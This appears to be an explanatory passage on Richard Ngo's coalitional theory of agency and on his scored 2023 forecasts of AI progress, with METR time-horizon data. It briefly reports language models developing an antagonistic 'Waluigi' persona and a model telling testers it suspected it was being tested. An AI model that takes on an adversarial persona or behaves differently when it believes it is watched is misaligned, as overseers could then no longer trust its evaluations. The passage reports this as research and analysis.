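Ngo proposes that agents instead merge by adopting an incentive-compatible procedure, so that none of them gains by lying or cheating. The best-known example is "I cut, you choose", where the cutter has reason to cut evenly and nobody has to ask about anyone's utilities. Members could also each control one type of decision, vote between two options, or choose a member to delegate to. He suggests they pick a procedure by bargaining, perhaps using the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Agreeing on a procedure is more practical than agreeing on outcomes, since nobody can list every situation in advance.

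A rule for cutting cake has no beliefs or goals, even if the people using it do, so Ngo also works in the other direction, starting with an active inference agent. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals inside that agent, and asks how to stop the subagents from gaming one another. A cluster can be as small as one's attitudes to a single object or as large as an ideology.

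He proposes that subagents combine their beliefs through an internal prediction market. Theorists usually average conflicting predictions, giving more weight to confident ones, but this gives subagents a reason to misstate their confidence. In a market, a share pays 1 if a statement turns out true. A subagent that thinks rain is 60 percent likely will buy a share in "rain" at 0.40, expecting to gain 0.20. If shares in "rain" cost 0.60 and shares in "no rain" cost 0.50, anyone can sell one of each for 1.10, pay out 1, and keep the difference, so trading removes the contradiction. Garrabrant and his colleagues have worked out the theory of such markets for logical statements.

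Actions need a different mechanism. A trader who expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but a subagent that wants the plan to happen has to control every part. Ngo suggests an auction, which he calls a hunch, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and keep the reward. The idea is based on work by Abram Demski and others. A subagent that expects a reward of 10 loses by paying 12, which gives it a reason not to overbid. A commenter pointed out that it might overbid anyway, to mislead its rivals and profit later.

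A market cannot settle which values are right, because no later event can show the answer. For this question, Ngo follows Newberry and Ord, who model moral uncertainty as a parliament and recommend random-ballot voting. This procedure draws one vote at random and enacts it, so each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

Suppose one faction has 60 percent of the votes and another has 40, and each faction's favourite is worth 1 to itself and nothing to the other. Without a compromise, the larger faction can expect 0.6 and the smaller 0.4. If a compromise is worth 0.7 to each, both gain by switching all their votes to it. Under majority rule the larger faction would get 1, so it would have no reason to compromise. Ngo expects repeated bargains like this to combine smaller coalitions into larger ones.

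The factions still need a way to hold each other to the bargain. If the smaller one votes for the compromise and the larger one secretly votes for its favourite, the larger one expects 0.88 rather than 0.7. The smaller one could also cheat and expect 0.82. Ngo acknowledges that random ballots are also open to threats, because members gain by starting from extreme positions. If the smaller faction threatens to vote for something worth −0.5 to the larger, the larger faction's expected value without a deal falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and it will accept compromises it would otherwise have refused.

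Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that the two routes lead to similar results, with utility maximizers who bargain over procedures settling, in many cases, on something like this system of markets, auctions and votes. The coalition's beliefs would then be the prices in its market, and its goals would be the results of its votes.

### What researchers have proved

The hypothesis is still unproven. To support it, Ngo cites work by Andrew Critch on merging agents that disagree about the future. Critch found that such agents should in effect bet their influence on their predictions, so that whoever turns out to be right gains more say. Ngo reads this as evidence that bargaining leads naturally to prediction markets, though Critch's result does not cover auctions or voting.

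He has since helped prove some results about a simpler kind of coalition. One of his co-authors, Su Hyeong Lee, was a fellow at MATS, a programme in which Ngo mentors junior researchers. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define its utility for each outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They chose this measure because training pushes language models to raise the log-probability of text. A member benefits from a coalition if its expected utility is higher under the coalition's distribution than under its own.

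The members can combine their distributions in two ways. Linear pooling averages their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never make every member better off. Logarithmic pooling sometimes can, but only when there are three or more possible outcomes.

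Suppose two members each assign a probability of 69.9 percent to an outcome they both favour, 30 percent to a second choice, and 0.1 percent to the other's second choice. Each member alone has an expected utility of −0.62 (in natural logarithms). Logarithmic pooling with equal weights raises the shared favourite to 95 percent and each member's expected utility to −0.53. Averaging the probabilities instead leaves the favourite at 69.9 percent and raises the outcome each member likes least from 0.1 to 15 percent, so each member's expected utility falls to −1.47.

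Linear pooling amounts to making a randomly chosen member dictator. Random-ballot voting does the same if everyone votes for their own favourite, so in this model it cannot benefit everyone unless the members strike deals first. The paper assumes that members don't bargain or lie about their distributions. Two of its results are awkward for a scale-free theory. Some sets of agents cannot all benefit from logarithmic pooling, whatever weights they choose, and when an agent gains from joining a coalition, its own subagents don't necessarily gain too.

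Another question is when a coalition counts as an agent. A reviewer of Kulveit's post offered a toy model in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. Each may have a good reason to toss, for example if it expects the other to anticipate any fixed choice. But if both toss, the pair can't be explained as a single utility maximizer that strictly prefers tossing, because at least one fixed pair of choices would give that maximizer just as much utility. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) identifies a similar gap in cooperative game theory, which models when subgroups might form and what they might achieve, but not whether they are unified agents.

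Ngo lets fellows in his MATS research stream choose their topics, as long as they aim at a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One recent project treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests. Another uses evolutionary models of selection at several levels to describe circuits in neural networks. A third extends Löbian cooperation, in which two programs cooperate because each can prove that the other will, to programs that use probabilities.

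### Whether coalitions would last

After Ngo spoke at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, one critic wrote a long response arguing that agents don't need subagents. A basic chess program has none, since it just searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed rule. And if every agent consists of smaller ones, the division has to stop somewhere. Ngo accepts that it stops at subagents with very narrow tasks. A subagent that picks up a cup might assign a utility of 1 to succeeding within a second, 0 to failing and −10 to knocking the cup over, and he is willing to call such a subagent a utility maximizer.

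The critic also expected that a successful coalition would stop being a coalition. Optimization might turn its subagents into parts of a single machine, much as the specialised organisms in a Portuguese man o' war colony behave like a single animal, or the subagents might choose a leader at random and obey it. Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is very inefficient. In the 60/40 vote, it gives the factions 0.6 and 0.4 when they could have had 0.7 each. He conceded that coalitions can decay, as democracies sometimes fall into dictatorship, but said that countries where this happens tend to be overtaken by those that remain democracies. Another commenter doubted that this would continue once AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people. A few centuries of democracy are also weak evidence about how minds are structured.

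Ngo accepts that a good enough planner could do without a coalition. The chess program Stockfish, for example, makes moves that violate every rule of thumb because it has calculated their consequences. But he thinks planning that precisely in the real world would take far more than superintelligence. Until an agent can do it, he argues, it needs subagents that can object to a clever plan without having to argue in the planner's own terms. The critic later came to doubt that the standard theory was complete, but still wasn't convinced that coalitions were the right replacement. He had also pointed out that the best machine learning systems don't look much like coalitions. Ngo did not debate this point, saying their intuitions were too far apart to resolve in writing.

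Other readers thought that natural selection explained cooperation better than bargaining does. The organs of an animal live or die together, so evolution favors cooperation among them. People in a community share only part of their fate, and language models mostly train alone. On this view, the scale at which selection acts is special. One proponent suggested that the size of a cooperating group should match that scale, as in an ant colony, but admitted that this doesn't explain how millions of people can build a country and send rockets to the moon. Bargaining could help explain that. A theory could still be scale-free if it treated shared fate as varying between levels, but it would have to include selection, which Ngo's sketch leaves out.

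Another worry was that agents with simple, explicit goals can merge more easily, so people might feel pressure to simplify their values to join a winning coalition. Ngo agreed that the problem is real. Companies merge readily because they roughly maximize shareholder value, and royal marriages could unite countries because a monarch's interests stood in for everyone else's. If a small council ended up controlling AGI, a dictator could trade his country's support for a seat more easily than a democracy could. Ngo is still hopeful, because few existing agents want simpler goals and the universe has enough resources for most of them to gain from cooperating.

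### Why he thinks the theory could help with alignment

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues for this research while accepting Christiano's prediction that AI would advance without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He says Christiano and MIRI both saw a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AGI from scratch, so researchers who expected AGI to come from ordinary neural networks had little use for one. He argues that people could build an AGI without understanding intelligence and then use a theory of intelligence to align it.

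Ngo prefers theory to engineering because the best scientific theories hold far beyond the cases that inspired them, and nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence in advance. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. He also expects that, if the principles of agency are scale-free, evidence from economics, sociology and politics will improve technical alignment work, and vice versa.

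The work with Lee is one example of how theory might apply to language models. When a model is encouraged to adopt a benevolent persona, "Luigi", an antagonistic one can appear, which researchers call "Waluigi". Within their mathematical model, Lee and colleagues proved that strengthening Luigi produces a Waluigi, and that drawing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than strengthening Luigi alone. The comparison holds to first order, meaning for small changes, so the result supports trying the method but doesn't prove that it would make a deployed model safe.

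Some readers doubted that intelligence is simple enough for any theory of this kind. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands looks just like one that really is messy. He admitted that some fields have stayed messy. His examples are all successes, so they show that elegant theories can come as a surprise, but not how likely one is for intelligence. A contributor to the early work on Löbian cooperation loves agent foundations as mathematics and philosophy but sees little connection to the AIs companies are now building.

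If the theory succeeded, it could also speed up AI development. One commenter suggested that the mathematics of expected utility had already done so, by giving reinforcement learning a meaningful concept of reward. That possibility is awkward for Ngo, who criticises other researchers for advancing capabilities in the name of safety. He replied that he has intuitions about why conceptual progress helps alignment more than capabilities, but acknowledged "a deep gap" in his argument that he still has to bridge.

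## His 2023 forecasts of AI progress, scored

Forecasting was part of Ngo's job at OpenAI. In the spring of 2023, he published *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), which listed fourteen predictions for the end of 2025 that were specific enough to check. It also introduced a new scale for measuring progress towards AGI.

### The t-AGI scale

Ngo thought AGI was becoming less useful as a single threshold. He proposed calling a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The limit applies only to the people, and the AI can take as long as it needs. He gave examples of what each level would require:

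- one second: recognising objects in a picture;
- one minute: answering questions about a short passage of text;
- one hour: diagnosing a patient;
- one day: developing a new app;
- one month: founding a startup;
- one year: basically everything, since people can almost always divide longer projects into parts.

The scale also extends to groups. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that would outperform all eight billion people working together for a year.

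He ordered tasks by time because he thinks staying coherent over long periods is very hard. People still struggle with it, though he assumes evolution selected strongly for it. The longer a language model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more real time, so developers can collect fewer examples. One commenter doubted the argument from evolution, suggesting that people may be bad at abstract planning because it is too recent for selection to have improved it much.

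Ngo had come up with the scale two years earlier. He acknowledged that readers should allow for selection bias, because he wouldn't have shared the scale if events had changed his mind.

### The fourteen predictions

Ngo gave each prediction more than a 50 percent chance. He expected most to come true within about two years, but allowed two years and nine months because other people might judge them more strictly. Ten of the predictions were about what AI would do, and four named work that the best humans would still do better, though much more slowly.

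Some predictions became markets on Manifold, a forecasting site unrelated to Hsu's podcast, where people bet play money. The clearest result came from *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, which its creator resolved "no" on 17 January 2026. One trader had pointed out that models completed about half of one set of tasks lasting 4 to 15 minutes. But Ngo had predicted success on any ten-minute task, so an average score could not settle whether he was right.

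Ngo's peer review forecast is harder to score. Manifold hosted a market on it, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, whose creator planned to ask Ngo how AI compared with the median reviewer at a recent machine learning conference. Traders gave the prediction a 73 percent chance in August 2025. In a November 2025 editorial, later summarised by the newsletter Scalene, the journal NEJM AI described using people and AI together to review selected papers within seven days. This suggests that the editors found AI useful, but not that it reviewed papers better than most people do.

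Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI* is weak evidence about novels. No such book made the New York Times bestseller list by the end of 2025, but a book can be publishable, or very good, without selling that well. On romance, researchers at Brigham Young University reported in 2025 that 19 percent of the American adults they surveyed had chatted with an AI designed to act as a romantic partner.

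| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Evidence from the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI has human-level situational awareness: it understands what it is and how its actions affect the world | Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers that it suspected a test | Unclear: this shows some awareness, but not a human level of it |
| AI writes better multi-step plans than any individual, across many fields | Models wrote detailed business plans, but there was no known comparison as broad as the one Ngo described | Unclear: nobody had tested it properly |
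| AI reviews papers better than most peer reviewers | NEJM AI used it alongside people; Manifold traders gave the prediction 73 percent | Unclear: usefulness doesn't prove superiority |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Products such as Replit Agent built simple apps from a description and put them online | Right, at least for simple apps |
| AI beats any human on any ten-minute office computer task | The Manifold market resolved "no" | Wrong: AI could do many such tasks, but not all |
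| AI writes award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | A story generated with AI won second prize in a Chinese science-fiction contest in 2023 | Unclear: a person guided the story, and "publishable" is vague |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Leading models made clips lasting seconds, which people edited into longer films | Wrong: people still had to make the film coherent |
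| AI passes the 2023 replication tests | Models improved at many of the skills involved, but evaluators had largely moved on to other tests | Unclear |
| 5 percent of US adults report repeated romantic or sexual interactions with AI, and 1 percent a strong attachment | 19 percent in the Brigham Young survey had tried a romantic chatbot | Unclear: probably right about use, less certain about attachment |
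| AIs cooperate on a complex task without training for it | In the AI Village project, agents sharing a group chat raised about $2,000 for charity | Right, if their makers had not trained them to work together |
| The best humans still write better novels | No book presented as AI-written became a New York Times bestseller, according to Manifold | Right, though sales are a poor measure of quality |
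| The best humans are still better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days | Claude lost money running a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month | Right: it made mistakes a competent shopkeeper would avoid |
| The best humans still lead in scientific breakthroughs, though AI has proved at least one new theorem | DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply certain matrices, but people still made most major discoveries | Right, if AlphaEvolve's result counts as a theorem |
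| The best humans are still better at typical manual labour | Home robots such as 1X's Neo relied on remote human operators for many chores | Right |

Of the 14 predictions, six were right, two were wrong and six were unclear. All four about what humans would still do better were right. Of the ten about AI, only two were clearly right, and the two wrong ones overestimated AI.

Other forecasters made the same kind of mistake. *2025 in AI predictions* found that the forecasts it checked mostly overestimated progress, though people who expect rapid progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions. According to the research group Epoch AI, forecasters expected scores of around 90 percent on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified, but the best score was closer to 80.

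Whether the theorem forecast came true depends on how much human help is allowed. The draft rules of Manifold's *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* excluded any human guidance after training, and traders put the chance at 38 percent in April 2025. The evidence of AI's mathematical ability became much stronger in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test and helped solve long-standing open problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task. Many of those tasks may be harder than the ones Ngo had in mind, so the score doesn't show whether his ten-minute prediction has since come true.

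These results are weak evidence of Ngo's calibration, or how well his stated probabilities match how often he is right. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least six of eight predictions right about one time in seven, and someone who was right 90 percent of the time would get six or fewer right nearly one time in five. Counting the unclear predictions would not help much, since the total could then be anywhere from six to twelve out of fourteen.

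"More than 50 percent" covers 51 and 99 percent, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether Ngo had been confident enough. The predictions are also not independent, since faster progress would make most of the first ten more likely and the last four less likely. The table can show that he was not wildly wrong about the abilities of AI in 2025. Testing his calibration would take many more predictions, each with an exact probability and an agreed way to judge it.

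### How fast t has grown

In the comments on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, asked how soon AI would be able to work coherently for several days. Ngo called his answer "very haphazard". He started from one-second AGI in 2023 and guessed that the time span would grow tenfold every 1.5 years, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. He said he could probably be persuaded to double or halve the 1.5 years.

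Tenfold growth in 18 months means doubling about every 5.4 months. Starting from one second in spring 2023, t would have reached about 68 seconds by the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the post, where Ngo wrote that existing systems were close to one-minute AGI and "a couple of years off" from one-hour AGI. At his rate, reaching one hour takes 5.3 years from one second and 2.7 years from one minute, so his remark fits the rate only if AI was already at about one minute. His prediction that AI would master every ten-minute computer task by the end of 2025 requires the same starting point.

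Nobody has measured t directly. The closest substitute is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in a March 2025 paper. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which each model's success rate fell to 50 percent. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has continued the measurements with a larger set of tasks.

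Ngo's guess about the rate looks very good by this measure. METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about five minutes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to the website Aigazine. The figure therefore doubled about every five and a half months, almost exactly Ngo's rate. The match is partly luck, since METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from just under 2 hours to over 20, which is consistent with a doubling time of about four to seven months.

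The horizons are far longer than the 68 seconds Ngo's rate implied, but a model with a five-hour horizon isn't a five-hour AGI. METR's tasks come mainly from software and research engineering and have answers METR can check, whereas t-AGI covers most cognitive tasks. Completing a task half the time is also different from doing it better than most experts. A model's horizon shrinks sharply if it has to succeed more reliably. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent.

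The exact horizons are also uncertain because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the comparison with Ngo's rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

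Tenfold steps aren't equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This complicates Ngo's scale, because t could rise quickly over one range and slowly over the next even if the underlying technology improved steadily.

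### Faster growth, and new kinds of learning

Kokotajlo expected the growth of t to accelerate. He guessed that t would reach 100 seconds in 2025 and 2,000 seconds in 2026, then rise without limit in 2027. He thought AIs that had mastered 2,000-second tasks would need only a little more training to manage much longer ones. They would also automate much of AI research, so each improvement would speed up the next. He expected AI to overtake people by the end of 2027 in everything Ngo thought would still be beyond it in 2025, except perhaps manual labour.

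Kokotajlo's forecasts deserved some weight. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* judged the predictions in a scenario he wrote in 2021 to be "generally very impressive". He saw that his disagreement with Ngo would be hard to settle in time, because their forecasts diverged strongly only when it was "pretty much too late". He proposed watching for signs that automation was speeding up AI research.

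Growth in time horizons did accelerate. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that they doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days historically. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that they were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

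It had not slowed by November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Ngo's constant rate is now too slow for this measure, but the recent growth is also steady, so it isn't yet the runaway curve that Kokotajlo drew.

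Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures Project, has found that some of his later forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that by the end of 2025, AI had sped up AI research less than expected. That year, Kokotajlo said he expected strong AGI in the next five to ten years.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who also commented on the post, objected to measuring tasks by their length at all, because he thought it mattered more what a person did in that time. He had once spent a month or two working out the design of an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end he had developed new concepts that let him answer questions about it almost instantly. He thought AI could soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which might also take a person a month, but he expected novel research like his lidar work to be "forever beyond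 LLMs" without new algorithms.

Ngo replied that his scale already covered the case, since a month of original research requires a one-month AGI. He agreed that AI wouldn't master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. He also thought Byrnes underestimated how hard it is to summarize a book, because an expert who spent a month on it would develop new concepts about it too, and AI would take much longer to match that than to write a passable summary.

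The evidence since then is mixed. Byrnes had also said that AI would find it hard to build new fields of mathematics. Solving long-standing open problems is not quite the same thing, but it makes "forever" look much too strong. But Faisal reports that no model met the required standard on METR's judgement-heavy tasks. Hong (2026) gave six models real work from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These failures fit Byrnes's view that length isn't the main difficulty, but they don't show that learning new concepts is the cause.

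### What Ngo expects now

Ngo told Hsu that he expects t to keep rising gradually over the next 10 to 15 years. After GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, he had started talking about things becoming "pretty crazy" within a decade, but he now thinks robustness and autonomy are taking longer than people expected. An AI running a company would have to act sensibly for months while very intelligent people tried to cheat it out of its money. He would not be surprised if larger models eventually learned to do this, but sees no particular reason to expect it from the next tenfold increase in computing power.

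He did not say how high t would be after those 10 to 15 years. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. Ngo's forecast could then be right only if reliable performance in a hostile world lags far behind success on software tasks, as he believes it does.

Ngo also writes in *What just happened?* that he doubts there will be a software-only singularity. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that even fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

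The best evidence against Ngo's doubt is METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, which found the kind of early sign Kokotajlo wanted people to watch for. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

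The estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

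A twofold speed-up is still far short of a software-only singularity, which would require each improvement to make the next one come faster, and to keep doing so without more chips. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. Ngo's doubt is still reasonable, but AI is already speeding up the work that such a singularity would depend on.
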